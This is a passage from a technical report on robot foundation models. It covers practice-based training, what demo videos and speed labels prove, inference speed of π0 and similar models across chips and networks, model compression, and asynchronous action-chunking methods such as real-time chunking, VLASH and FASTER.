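Suppose the value function estimates that 300 steps remain, so the value is −300. After 50 steps, it estimates that 230 remain. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the robot finished that part of the job 20 steps sooner than expected. Recap marks movements with a high enough advantage as good and the rest as bad, and trains the model on both. When the robot works, the program prompts the model for good movements only. People can also take over during practice to correct mistakes, and Recap marks these corrections as good.

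On espresso making and the hardest laundry task, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Successes per hour depend on both speed and reliability. A robot that takes 120 seconds per attempt and succeeds half the time completes 15 tasks an hour. At 100 seconds per attempt and a 90% success rate, it completes about 32.

Practice also made the robots faster at tasks they could already do. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made a total of 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased speed. Successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Assembling boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

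These gains required training compute, many hours of robot time, and people to judge the attempts and reset the scene, but not a larger network or a faster chip on the robot. Cheaper compute lowers only the first of these costs.

### Robots can outrun people but struggle with beans

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). The human record is 9.58 seconds. The winning robot in 2025 took more than 20 seconds, according to AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026).

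Gil's *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (2026) reports that robots at the same games had a harder time picking up beans with tweezers and opening jars, but it gives no scores. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch Moravec's paradox, in which what seems hard to people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Computing speed didn't limit running robots as it did RT-2, because a running controller is usually a small network, often with a million parameters or fewer, that mainly reads joint angles and motion sensors. At 16 bits per parameter, a million parameters take up 2 megabytes, which Jetson Thor could read from memory in about 7 microseconds, compared with 19 milliseconds for π0. Even an older robot computer could run such a controller hundreds of times a second.

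The new sprint record is poor evidence that cheaper inference makes robots faster. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst quoted by Live Science, attributes the record mostly to mechanical changes. The robots had no hands or wrists, which made them lighter and moved the remaining weight closer to the body. They also could not stop without crashing. Cheaper compute may still have helped with training, because developers often train running controllers on huge numbers of simulated steps.

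Picking up a bean takes less power, but the robot has to see the bean, line up the tweezers and press with the right force. The robotics professor Jonathan Roberts argues that the hardest part is recognising when something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. A long task also gives a robot many chances to fail. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time, but can't recover from mistakes, completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

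### What a true-speed label proves

If a true-speed label is accurate, the robot moved as fast as it appears to, and any pauses in a continuous shot lasted as long as they seem to. A person may still have operated the robot remotely. At the Beijing games, teams could use remote control for half credit in many of the practical contests, according to Gil. Running races had to be autonomous, but weightlifting and jumping did not.

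A developer can also cut out a long pause or a dropped object and play the remaining footage at normal speed. Even a continuous shot may be the best of many attempts. The retrained ACT model disconnected the toy bomb's battery in only 6 of 27 attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 92% chance of at least one video of a success.

The label also doesn't show how much the robot practised beforehand. Physical Intelligence's box-folding robot made 1,920 attempts over its two rounds of practice, so a video of it folding a box is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar job. The company's laundry demonstration is more informative, because the robot folded 50 items it had not seen before, in a home that was also new to it.

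Long, uninterrupted recordings make it harder to hide failures. Physical Intelligence reports one in which its robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes in a factory. But the length of a run can still be unclear. The company's post describes espresso making from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., or 18 hours, while Amin and colleagues give 13 hours without a break. Viewers would learn more from a visible clock and a count of spoiled drinks than from the speed label alone.

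## How fast a robot's model can compute, and on which machine

Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia calculated that the robot model π0 could run between 19 and 314 times a second, depending on the chip. Real systems are slower, sometimes by a factor of three or more, and software accounts for much of the gap. A robot without a fast chip can send its camera images to a server. Over a good network, the answer usually comes back sooner than the robot could compute it.

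### How π0 produces movements

π0 has a vision encoder for the camera images, a language model that combines them with the written instruction, and a small diffusion network that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, call the action expert. The action expert predicts 50 movements at once, which together form an action chunk. For a robot with two arms, each movement might consist of 14 numbers, so a chunk contains 700. The action expert starts with 700 random numbers and refines all of them in ten denoising steps, much as an image model turns noise into a picture.

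The camera images stay the same during the ten denoising steps, so the vision encoder and the language model run only once per chunk, and the action expert reuses their stored results. The action expert runs at every step, which is why Black and colleagues kept it small, at about 300 million parameters. On an RTX 4090 with three cameras, they measured 14 ms for the vision encoder, 32 ms for the language model and 27 ms for all the denoising steps, or 73 ms in total.

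Action chunks let a slow model control a fast robot. Most of the robots in the study make 50 movements a second, so a chunk of 50 movements covers one second. The robot carries out the first 25 movements and then switches to a new chunk, so the model has to run only about twice a second. The number of movements the robot carries out from each chunk is called the execution horizon.

The drawback is that the robot reacts slowly. Suppose it stands still while it computes, and a cup starts to slide just after the cameras have taken their images. The robot finishes computing, carries out its 25 movements, takes new images and computes again before it can respond:

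longest reaction time = 2 × computing time + time to carry out the movements

| Computing time | Execution horizon | Longest reaction time | Share of time spent paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 ms | 25 movements | 646 ms | 13% |
| 3 ms | 25 movements | 506 ms | 1% |
| 73 ms | 5 movements | 246 ms | 42% |
| 3 ms | 5 movements | 106 ms | 3% |

A faster chip alone shortens the reaction time by only about a fifth. Its main benefit is letting the developer choose a much shorter execution horizon without making the robot constantly stop and start.

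### What each chip could do

VLA-Perf, the program that Jiang and colleagues wrote, uses the roofline model to calculate the shortest time for each operation in π0 and adds up the results. These are its figures for three cameras, without any network delay:

| Chip | Vision encoder | Language model | Action expert | Total | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 6.1 ms | 20.3 ms | 26.2 ms | 52.6 ms | 19 |
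| RTX 4090 | 4.0 ms | 19.8 ms | 7.3 ms | 31.1 ms | 32 |
| A100 | 2.1 ms | 10.5 ms | 3.6 ms | 16.2 ms | 62 |
| H100 | 0.7 ms | 3.3 ms | 2.1 ms | 6.2 ms | 163 |
| B100 | 0.4 ms | 1.9 ms | 0.9 ms | 3.2 ms | 314 |

Thor and the RTX 4090 take about the same time to run the language model, but Thor takes 3.6 times as long to run the action expert. The language model processes 800 tokens each time the chip fetches the model's parameters, so arithmetic speed limits the RTX 4090 and its faster memory doesn't help. The action expert processes only 50 movements per fetch, so memory bandwidth limits it on every chip in the table.

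A short calculation comes close to VLA-Perf's figure for Thor. The action expert has 293 million parameters of 2 bytes each, and Thor has to fetch them ten times at 270 gigabytes a second:

293 million × 2 bytes × 10 = 5.9 gigabytes

5.9 gigabytes / 270 gigabytes per second ≈ 22 ms

VLA-Perf's 26 ms is slightly higher, probably because the chip also has to fetch intermediate results. The arithmetic for all ten steps would take less than 1 ms. Doubling Thor's arithmetic speed would therefore barely shorten this stage, but doubling its memory bandwidth would roughly halve it.

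Predicting more movements adds little computing time, for the same reason. On a B100, a chunk of 250 movements would take only 11% longer to compute than a chunk of 50. A version of π0 that produced the numbers one at a time, as RT-2 did, would need 700 passes and take 328 ms per chunk, about 100 times as long.

Using fewer denoising steps saves time, especially on chips with slow memory. Going from ten steps to two would save Thor about 21 ms and let it run π0 about 32 times a second. The loss of accuracy may be small on easy tasks. *vla.cpp* tested GR00T N1.7 on an RTX 3060, where each run took about 33 ms plus 5.8 ms per step. With anything from 1 to 16 steps, the robot succeeded in 95 to 99 of 100 simulated attempts. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that going from ten steps to two cut another model's computing time from 283 to 148 ms on an RTX 3090, but it gives success rates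 only for ten steps.

### How close real systems come

VLA-Perf gives upper limits on speed because it assumes every operation reaches the chip's full arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. When Jiang and colleagues compared its predictions with a carefully tuned program on an RTX 4090, the program reached 73% of the predicted speed with one camera and 83% with three.

That check covers only one chip and unusually good software. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 246 ms for π0 on Thor, almost five times VLA-Perf's figure. Compiling the model, which merges many small operations into fewer kernels, reduced this to 163 ms, still three times the calculated time. Some of the difference may come from different settings or chip specifications. Zhou and colleagues estimate Thor's peak speed at 258 trillion 16-bit operations a second,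 whereas Jiang and colleagues use 400 trillion. A developer who planned for 19 runs a second on Thor might get only six, even with the compiled model.

### Larger models and longer memories

Jiang and colleagues also calculated speeds for enlarged versions of π0. Nobody has trained these models, so the figures show only how fast they could run.

| Parameters | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
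| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19.0 runs a second | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | does not fit | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | does not fit | does not fit | 9.6 |

Giving a model a memory of earlier images also slows it down. π0 uses only the current images, so it has no record of which drawer the robot has already opened. If it kept the results from the last 100 sets of images, Thor's speed would fall from 19 to 8 runs a second. With 1,000 sets, Thor would do 1.3 runs a second and a B100 about 12. At ten sets a second, 1,000 sets would cover 100 seconds.

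The enlarged versions use all their parameters for every token, but mixture-of-experts models can grow with much less added delay. Yu and colleagues measured 115 ms per chunk with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 216 ms with a 552-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The robot needs only the first half of the larger model's layers. The action network took about 70 ms in both cases. However, the larger model needed four H200 data-centre chips, compared with one for the smaller model.

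The slower model also finished a real task sooner. Yu and colleagues had a two-armed robot plug a phone charger into a power strip, with ten attempts for each model:

| Model behind the action network | Delay per chunk | Successes | Median time for successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion parameters | 311 ms | 4 of 10 | 147 s |
| π0.5 | 262 ms | 8 of 10 | 132 s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion parameters | 384 ms | 9 of 10 | 114 s |

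The largest model saved time in lining up the plug and pushing it in. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 8 successes from 9, but the result is a good reason to time whole tasks as well as individual runs. The power strip also stayed still, so the extra delay mattered less than it would have with a moving target.

### On the robot, on a nearby server or in the cloud

A robot can run its model on its own computer, on a server in the same building or in a distant data centre. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0 in each case. Running it on the robot's own Jetson Thor would take 52.6 ms.

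| Connection | Server with a B100 | Server with an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cable (10 gigabits a second) | 3.3 ms | 31.2 ms |
| Ordinary cable (1 gigabit a second) | 3.8 ms | 31.6 ms |
| Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 36.2 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 10.8 ms | 38.7 ms |
| 5G | 27.8 ms | 55.7 ms |
| 4G | 73.0 ms | 100.9 ms |
| Cable and a well-connected cloud | 23.4 ms | not calculated |
| 4G and a distant cloud | 273.4 ms | not calculated |

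Using a server shortens the delay if

network delay < computing time on the robot − computing time on the server

A B100 server would finish computing 49 ms sooner than Thor. It would therefore be faster overall over 5G, which adds about 25 ms, but slower over 4G, which adds 70 ms. An RTX 4090 saves only about 21 ms, slightly less than the 5G delay.

The measured speeds favour servers more strongly. Once compiled, π0 took 163 ms on Thor and 35 ms on an RTX 4090, so the server would be faster as long as the network added less than 128 ms. Even 4G would meet that limit. But if a small model took only 10 ms on the robot, no server could beat that over 5G.

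VLA-Perf assumes a fixed network delay and bandwidth, but real Wi-Fi can slow down or drop out as a robot moves around a building. Black and colleagues measured about 13 ms of network delay for their mobile robot, compared with the 5 to 8 ms that VLA-Perf assumes for recent Wi-Fi. If the connection failed, a robot with 25 unused movements could continue for another half second, but it would be acting on old images.

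Dividing the model between the robot and the server rarely helps. If the server runs the large language model and the robot runs the small action expert, the robot has to download the language model's stored results, which the action expert needs. These take up about 15 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a finished chunk of actions, and downloading them takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. Jiang and colleagues found that this arrangement was always slower than running everything on the server, and that it was faster than running everything on Thor only when the connection was the fastest cable.

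An arm bolted to a factory floor can use a nearby server with little delay, and the server can hold a larger model than the arm's own computer could. A robot that works outdoors or has to keep moving safely without a connection needs at least some of its control on board.

### What a robot computer costs to buy and run

Robots with their own computers also need ones that are affordable and don't drain the battery. Zhou and colleagues compared five computers on price, energy and speed, all running π0:

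| Computer | Price | Time per run | Time per run after compiling | Energy, compared with Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | $3,500 | 102 ms | 35 ms | 1.9 times |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor | $3,400 | 246 ms | 163 ms | 1 |
| Intel B60 Pro | $599 | 307 ms | not reported | 5.0 times |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | $1,030 | 818 ms | 350 ms | 2.0 times |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | $1,999 | 921 ms | not reported | 1.5 times |

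The Intel card costs about a sixth as much as the RTX 4090 and takes three times as long, so it offers almost twice as many runs per second per dollar. The card could suit a stationary arm that sorts parts, but it used five times as much energy as Thor, which would be a serious problem for a robot on batteries.

Software can reverse the ranking of two chips by runs per dollar. With compiling, the RTX 4090 offers about 50% more runs per dollar than the Intel card did without compiling. Compiling might speed up the Intel card too, so the comparison reflects the available software as much as the chips. Compiling made π0 2.9 times as fast on the RTX 4090 but only 1.5 times as fast on Thor.

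Parameter count is also a poor guide to speed. Diffusion Policy, an older and much smaller model, took 378 ms on the RTX 4090 because it used 100 denoising steps.

Zhou and colleagues assume that a model is equally capable on every computer if the number format stays the same. That is true in LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks they used, because the scene does not change while the model computes. On a moving conveyor belt, a model that takes 921 ms would probably fail much more often than one that takes 35 ms.

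### Faster software on the same graphics card

*Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the tuned program that Jiang and colleagues used as their check. With two cameras, a straightforward version of π0 took 106.5 ms per run on an RTX 4090. Better software reduced this to 27.3 ms without retraining the model or changing the chip. At that speed, π0 can process every image from a camera that takes 30 a second.

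The largest gain came from recording the launches of more than a thousand kernels and replaying them as a single command, which roughly halved the time.

Simplifying the calculations saved another 7 to 8 ms. For example, if a network multiplies its input x by a fixed grid of numbers B and then by another fixed grid A, the program can multiply the grids in advance:

A(Bx) = (AB)x

Each run then needs one multiplication instead of two. Ma and colleagues also merged operations that read the same data, and adjusted how the chip divides large multiplications. One multiplication had been divided into 144 blocks, but the RTX 4090 has 128 processing units, so most units sat idle while the last 16 blocks ran. Dividing the work more evenly saved less than 0.1 ms.

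By one estimate, the card could not run π0 in less than about 20.6 ms, so better software could save at most another quarter of the running time. Going much faster would take a better chip, fewer bits per number or a different model.

To test the faster program, Ma and colleagues trained π0 to catch a falling pen. One gripper dropped the pen, and a second gripper about 30 centimetres below had to close at the right moment. The camera took about 67 ms to deliver an image, the model 27 ms and the gripper up to 60 ms, a total of about 154 ms. With the original program, the total would have been about 233 ms, longer than the 200 ms between release and closing in the training examples. With the faster program, the robot caught the pen in all ten attempts.

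The test shows that a model with billions of parameters can react about as fast as a person, but the task was very simple. The model had no instruction to follow and only had to decide when to close the gripper, after training on 600 recordings of that one event. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny neural network of a decades-old type could have learned the task. The test doesn't show whether π0 could catch a cup that might fall in any direction.

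Ma and colleagues also propose producing control signals 480 times a second by running the action expert 16 times within each 33 ms camera interval. Their timings show that the RTX 4090 can do this while also running the language model once per interval. Each run of the action expert would read a force sensor and adjust the next few movements, so a robot could stop pushing within a few milliseconds of touching something hard. This is only a design so far. Developers would still have to change the action expert to accept force readings and produce usable movements after every step, then test it on a robot.

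### Small models without a language model

Leaving out the large language model also saves time. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines an image encoder, the small text encoder BERT, and a network that predicts a whole chunk of actions in one pass. The model has 0.2 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as π0, and uses under 1 gigabyte of graphics memory.

On an RTX 4090, TurboVLA took 31.2 ms per chunk, compared with 238.8 ms for π0.5. It succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 simulated LIBERO attempts, slightly more than the 96.9% reported for π0.5. In four real tasks, including stacking bowls and pressing a stapler, it succeeded in 87.5% of attempts and did about as well as π0.5.

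The speed comparison exaggerates the advantage of the smaller model, TurboVLA. Xie and colleagues measured 219 ms for π0, but Ma and colleagues ran it in 27.3 ms on the same type of card with tuned software. With similar tuning, TurboVLA took 7.4 ms, which makes it about 3.7 times as fast as π0, rather than seven times.

LIBERO also requires little understanding of language. When Xie and colleagues replaced the written instructions with a number for each task, the success rate fell by only one percentage point, to 96.6%. A model can therefore do well by recognising which of a few familiar tasks to perform. They say that TurboVLA is not designed for open-ended requests such as "clean the room", and they tested it only on tabletop tasks.

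TurboVLA might also run quickly on a robot's own computer. Thor could read the model's 216 million parameters from memory in about 1.6 ms. However, the published times are all for an RTX 4090, and Thor has often run far below its theoretical speed.

### Compressed models on cheap robot computers

Some models don't fit on the cheapest robot computers. The entry-level Jetson Orin Nano has 8 gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with the rest of the robot's software. *vla.cpp* found that five of seven models could load on it, but GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 were too large.

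BitVLA, which stores most of its parameters as −1, 0 or 1, fits on the Orin Nano. It completed all 200 simulated attempts at simple tasks on that machine. In a separate test of longer tasks, it succeeded in 83.5% of attempts.

Packing BitVLA's parameters tightly reduced its file to about a quarter of the original size, but the computing time stayed the same. The model became faster only when *vla.cpp* introduced a kernel that multiplies these small numbers more efficiently. On the larger Jetson AGX Orin, the kernel cut the average computing time per movement from 407 to 101 ms, fast enough for about ten movements a second.

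Other compressed models show the same pattern. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) stored π0.5 with 2 bits per parameter, reducing its size from 6.5 to 1.6 gigabytes. On an RTX 6000 Ada, the time per chunk fell only from 81.6 to 74.6 ms, and even that gain came from new kernels that multiply 8-bit whole numbers. On Thor, the smaller version used 44% less memory while running.

Low-precision arithmetic gives a larger speed-up, but it can make the robot less reliable. In *FoldQuantVLA*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran models with 4-bit parameters and 4-bit intermediate results on a Jetson AGX Orin, which made them 1.20 to 1.33 times as fast. When GR00T N1.7 used 4 bits throughout, it succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on four real tasks. Keeping some sensitive layers at 8 bits raised this to 92.5% and added only 1 ms.

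Models that write their output one token at a time can gain more from lower precision, because they fetch all their parameters for every token. *ASENA* (2026) describes a navigation model running on the Thor computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model took 2.7 seconds per decision at 16 bits and about 0.9 seconds at 8 bits. Halving the number of bits can at most halve the time spent fetching parameters, so better software or other changes must have contributed to the threefold speedup. Even at 8 bits, writing tokens took 78% of the time, and a walking robot could cover most of a metre before its next decision.

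*LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran a 4-bit model in 150.5 ms, or 6.6 times a second, on a Jetson Orin-class computer without a network connection. The paper leaves tests of how well the model performs tasks to future work, so it does not show whether the fast model is useful.

Compression can even make a model slower. In *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran SmolVLA, a model with about half a billion parameters, on a Jetson Orin Nano. Quantization cut peak memory use by up to 25%, but no compressed version was faster on average than the 16-bit original, because the program converted the parameters back to 16 bits during every run.

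Huang and colleagues then calculated what this would mean for a robot that carries out 20 movements a second and receives 20 at a time, so the computer would have one second to deliver each new set. The 16-bit version met that deadline in all 395 recorded requests, but the most heavily compressed version missed it in all 423 of its requests.

Running the model less often, and for less time, helped much more. In tests on a PC, SmolVLA originally used ten denoising steps and ran again after every movement, so an average simulated attempt took 90.8 seconds. With two denoising steps, the average fell to 46.8 seconds. When the robot also carried out 20 movements before each new run, and the model predicted only those 20, the average fell to 28.5 seconds. The success rate was then 78%, compared with 72% originally, but 50 attempts per setting are too few to show a real improvement. When the robot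 carried out 50 movements at a time, success fell to 56% and the average attempt took longer again.

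## Moving while the next action is being computed

A robot can keep moving while its model computes if it still has movements left from the last action chunk. Recent methods use this to remove pauses without making the motion jerky, even when the model takes 300 ms. They shorten reaction time much less, because the robot can't respond to something new until the model has processed an image of it.

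### Pausing, jerking and acting on an old view

Robots running π0 and π0.5 originally paused while the model computed each new chunk of actions, an approach called synchronous inference. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that this kept the robot from switching plans in mid-motion. But the training recordings didn't contain these pauses, so the model had never learned to deal with them.

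In asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the rest of the current one. Suppose each movement lasts 20 ms and the model takes 100 ms. The robot makes five movements before the new chunk is ready, so the first five in that chunk are out of date. The simplest program skips to the sixth, but the model computed that movement from images taken 100 ms earlier, when the arm was in a different position.

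The two chunks may also conflict. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) describe an arm approaching an obstacle, where the old chunk would take the arm over it and the new one would take it under. Either would work, but switching between them halfway jerks the arm, and averaging them can steer it into the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that chunks can conflict even when the robot pauses to compute, though computing during movement makes the problem worse.

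### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking (RTC), works like software that fills in a missing part of a photo so that it fits the rest. With π0.5, which predicts 50 movements of 20 ms each, it goes as follows:

1. Once the robot has made 25 movements since the last computation began, the program takes new images and starts the model. The old chunk still has 25 movements left.
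2. The program estimates the delay from the longest of the last ten. Suppose this is 120 ms, or six movements.
3. It fixes the first six movements of the new chunk to match the old one, because the robot will make those movements anyway.
4. It pulls the next 19 movements towards the old chunk, more weakly the further ahead they are.
5. The model fills in the last 25 freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the seventh movement.

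In this example, the strength of the pull on movement i, counting from zero, is

w = c(e^c − 1) / (e − 1), where c = (25 − i) / 20

The weight is 0.88 for the seventh movement, 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth. Fixing only the first six movements worked less well, because the plan could still change right after them.

The program applies these constraints while the model turns noise into movements. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk and compares it with the old one. It then works backwards through the network to find the change that would bring the two closer:

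corrected direction = network's direction + strength × change that reduces the weighted mismatch

Black, Galliker and Levine capped the correction strength at 5 because, with only five denoising steps, stronger corrections made the chunks unstable. The method needs no retraining, but the backward calculations raised π0.5's computing time on an RTX 4090 from 76 to 97 ms. Sending and resizing the images brought the total to 109 ms for a stationary robot and 139 ms for a mobile one.

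The researchers tested RTC on six tasks with two-armed robots, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable and making a bed. They also added 100 or 200 ms of delay to simulate a larger model or a distant server. The tests took 28 hours of robot time, with ten attempts at each task for every method and delay.

Throughput here means the share of a task completed divided by the time it took. RTC's throughput stayed the same as the delay grew, while the throughput of the robot that paused fell steadily. RTC had higher throughput at every delay, but the difference was statistically significant only with added delay. Two methods that averaged old and new chunks failed completely with added delay, because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

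RTC also seemed to reduce mistakes. Even when the researchers didn't count the time spent in pauses, the robot completed more of the work early in an attempt with RTC. The advantage was large for lighting the candle, the only task in which the robot could not try again.

These robots mostly handled objects that stayed still, so old images caused few problems. Delay mattered more in Kinetix, a simulator whose tasks include throwing, catching and balancing. RTC performed better there than the older methods its developers tested, but Tang and colleagues found that its success rate still fell rapidly as the delay grew.

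### Moving the extra work into training

RTC's backward calculations add to the delay it is meant to hide. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed them by training the model to continue a chunk that has already begun. They changed the training in three ways:

- The network accepts a different noise level for each movement in a chunk.
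- The first few movements come straight from the recording, without noise.
- Only errors in the remaining movements count.

During training, the number of given movements varies at random from 0 to 10, so the model learns to handle delays of up to 200 ms on a robot that makes 50 movements a second. When the robot is running, the program gives the model the movements the robot is about to make, and the model continues from them.

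On an H100 server, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 ms. With π0.6, a successor to π0.5, the two versions were about equally fast and reliable at building boxes and making espresso, and both were faster than pausing. In Kinetix, the newer version did better at delays of two movements or more and very slightly worse at shorter ones.

The newer version needs extra training, and developers have to choose the range of delays in advance. It also loses the gradual pull on later movements. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a form of that pull within the training method. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) extends real-time chunking to diffusion models that choose movements from a fixed vocabulary.

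### Why smooth motion can still mean slow reactions

Suppose a model takes 100 ms to compute a chunk and starts a new one every 500 ms. If a cup starts to slide just before the cameras take their images, the robot can respond 100 ms later. If it starts just after, the event has to wait 500 ms for the next computation to begin and another 100 ms for it to finish. The reaction therefore takes between 100 and 600 ms. If the cup is equally likely to slide at any moment, then

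average reaction time = computing time + interval between computations / 2

which is 100 + 250 = 350 ms. Halving the computing time lowers the average only to 300 ms, because the interval stays the same.

| Computing time | Interval between computations | Range of reaction times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 500 ms | 100 to 600 ms | 350 ms |
| 50 ms | 500 ms | 50 to 550 ms | 300 ms |
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 to 200 ms | 150 ms |
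| 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 to 100 ms | 75 ms |

*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and a similar one for robots that pause. Pausing adds half the computing time to the average, so the robot in the first row would take 400 ms instead of 350. Starting each computation as soon as the last one ends, as in the third row, saves 200 ms, four times as much as avoiding the pause. The formula leaves out the time that cameras and motors need.

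The robot folded shirts just as quickly when using RTC with 200 ms of added delay, but its reactions would still be slower. With a total delay of 109 ms and a new chunk every 500 ms, the average reaction would take about 360 ms. The added delay would raise that to about 560 ms.

### Predicting where the arm will be

VLASH, a method by Tang and colleagues, corrects for the arm's movement during computation. The robot's movements before the new chunk starts are already planned, so the program adds them to the arm's current position, which takes almost no computation. If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and has two movements of 1 centimetre left, the program gives the model a position of 12 centimetres.

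At first the models relied mainly on the images and made little use of the position they received. Tang and colleagues trained them on examples that paired one image with several later arm positions, each with its own correct movements, so they had to use the position to choose the right ones. In Kinetix, with a delay of four movements, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for switching to each new chunk.

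VLASH also runs the model continuously, which makes its reactions faster. On an H100 with one camera, π0.5 took 23.2 ms per run, so the longest reaction would take two runs, or 46.4 ms. Tang and colleagues report that this is 11.8 times faster than the 546.4 ms for a robot that pauses to compute and then makes 25 movements. Most of the improvement comes from not having to finish the 25 movements before reacting.

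Running π0.5 on a laptop with an RTX 5090, VLASH returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, while pausing, simple switching and the original RTC returned none. At whack-a-mole, it averaged 28.8 hits a round, compared with 11.0 for RTC and 3.2 for pausing.

VLASH predicts the robot's position but not the ball's. A ball moving at 3 metres a second travels about 9 centimetres during a 30 ms computation, while the model is still working from an image of the ball's earlier position.

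### Producing the first movement sooner

The robot needs the first movement of a chunk right away and the last one perhaps a second later, but models such as π0.5 finish computing all of them at the same time. Lu and colleagues found that the early movements are easier to predict and need fewer denoising steps. Their method, FASTER, computes the first movement in one denoising step and sends it to the robot while the model continues with the rest.

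With ten denoising steps and a chunk of 50, movement i, counting from zero, is ready when the noise level of the whole chunk falls from 1 to

u = 0.9 × (1 − (i / 49)^0.6)

or below. The first movement is ready after one step, the second after two, the eleventh after five and the last after all ten. If the robot will use only the first few, the program can stop early and start on a new image.

FASTER cuts the number of denoising steps before the first movement tenfold, but the total delay falls much less because the model still has to process the images and the instruction. The table compares FASTER with ordinary asynchronous inference when each method starts new computations as often as it can.

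| Model and chip | First movement, ordinary | First movement, FASTER | Average reaction, ordinary | Average reaction, FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80 ms | 62 ms | 130 ms | 112 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303 ms | 239 ms | 470 ms | 372 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 ms | 45 ms | 180 ms | 78 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 ms | 129 ms | 600 ms | 229 ms |

X-VLA, another robot model, gains more from FASTER because it spends a larger share of its time on denoising. Moving π0.5 from the cheaper RTX 4060 to the RTX 4090 makes its average reaction 3.6 times as fast, a much larger speedup than FASTER gives on either card.

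Lu and colleagues then trained π0.5 to play table tennis from about 14 minutes of demonstrations. A strong return scored 1, a weak one 0.5 and a miss 0. These are the averages over 15 balls:

| Method | RTX 4060 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing to compute | 0 | 0 |
| Simple switching | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| RTC, training version | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| FASTER | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The faster chip did not improve simple switching, but it helped the two better methods a lot. RTC on the faster chip did about as well as FASTER on the slower one. Fifteen balls is a small sample, but FASTER's improvement on the faster chip is too large to dismiss as chance.

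Computing the first movements faster can make them less accurate, though π0.5's success rate on LIBERO fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%. *RAVEL* (2026) extends the idea with a rolling chunk that releases each new movement after just one more pass through the action network.

### Comparing the methods

The developers of these methods tested them on different models and tasks. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares VLASH, both versions of RTC, and A2C2 under more similar conditions. A2C2 adds a small network that, before each movement, uses the latest image to correct what the large model planned.

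The table shows approximate results for SmolVLA on LIBERO. At 50 movements a second, a delay of 20 movements is 400 ms, about how long SmolVLA took to compute a chunk on an RTX 3090.

| Method | Success without delay | Success with a delay of 20 movements | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | 61% | 10% to 12% | 405 ms |
| RTC, original | 75% | 20% | 470 ms |
| RTC, trained for delays up to 8 | 60% | 25% | 403 ms |
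| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 | 57% to 61% | 56% | not reported |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | 405 ms, plus 7 ms per correction |

VLASH's result is probably inflated, because the program in this test used the arm's true future position from the recorded demonstrations, which a working robot would not have. The original RTC's lead without delay may also be partly due to its settings, which let it start a new chunk after 10 movements rather than the 50 in the main setting.

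In Kinetix, A2C2 solved more than 90% of tasks at a delay of eight movements, while simple switching solved fewer than 40%. The training version of RTC was steadier in Kinetix than on LIBERO, perhaps because the chunks were shorter. Agouzoul recommends the original RTC for short delays when retraining is impossible, the training version for short chunks, and A2C2 for long ones.

All these tests were simulated, with constant delays. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) included A2C2 in tests on real robots and found that its high running rate did not improve results. In Lu and colleagues' own comparison in Kinetix, FASTER solved 86.9% of tasks and VLASH 81.3%, but FASTER had a delay of one movement and VLASH four. The simulated policy has no large language model to run first, so FASTER cuts its delay fivefold, compared with only about 1.3-fold for π0.5.

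### A slow planner and a fast controller

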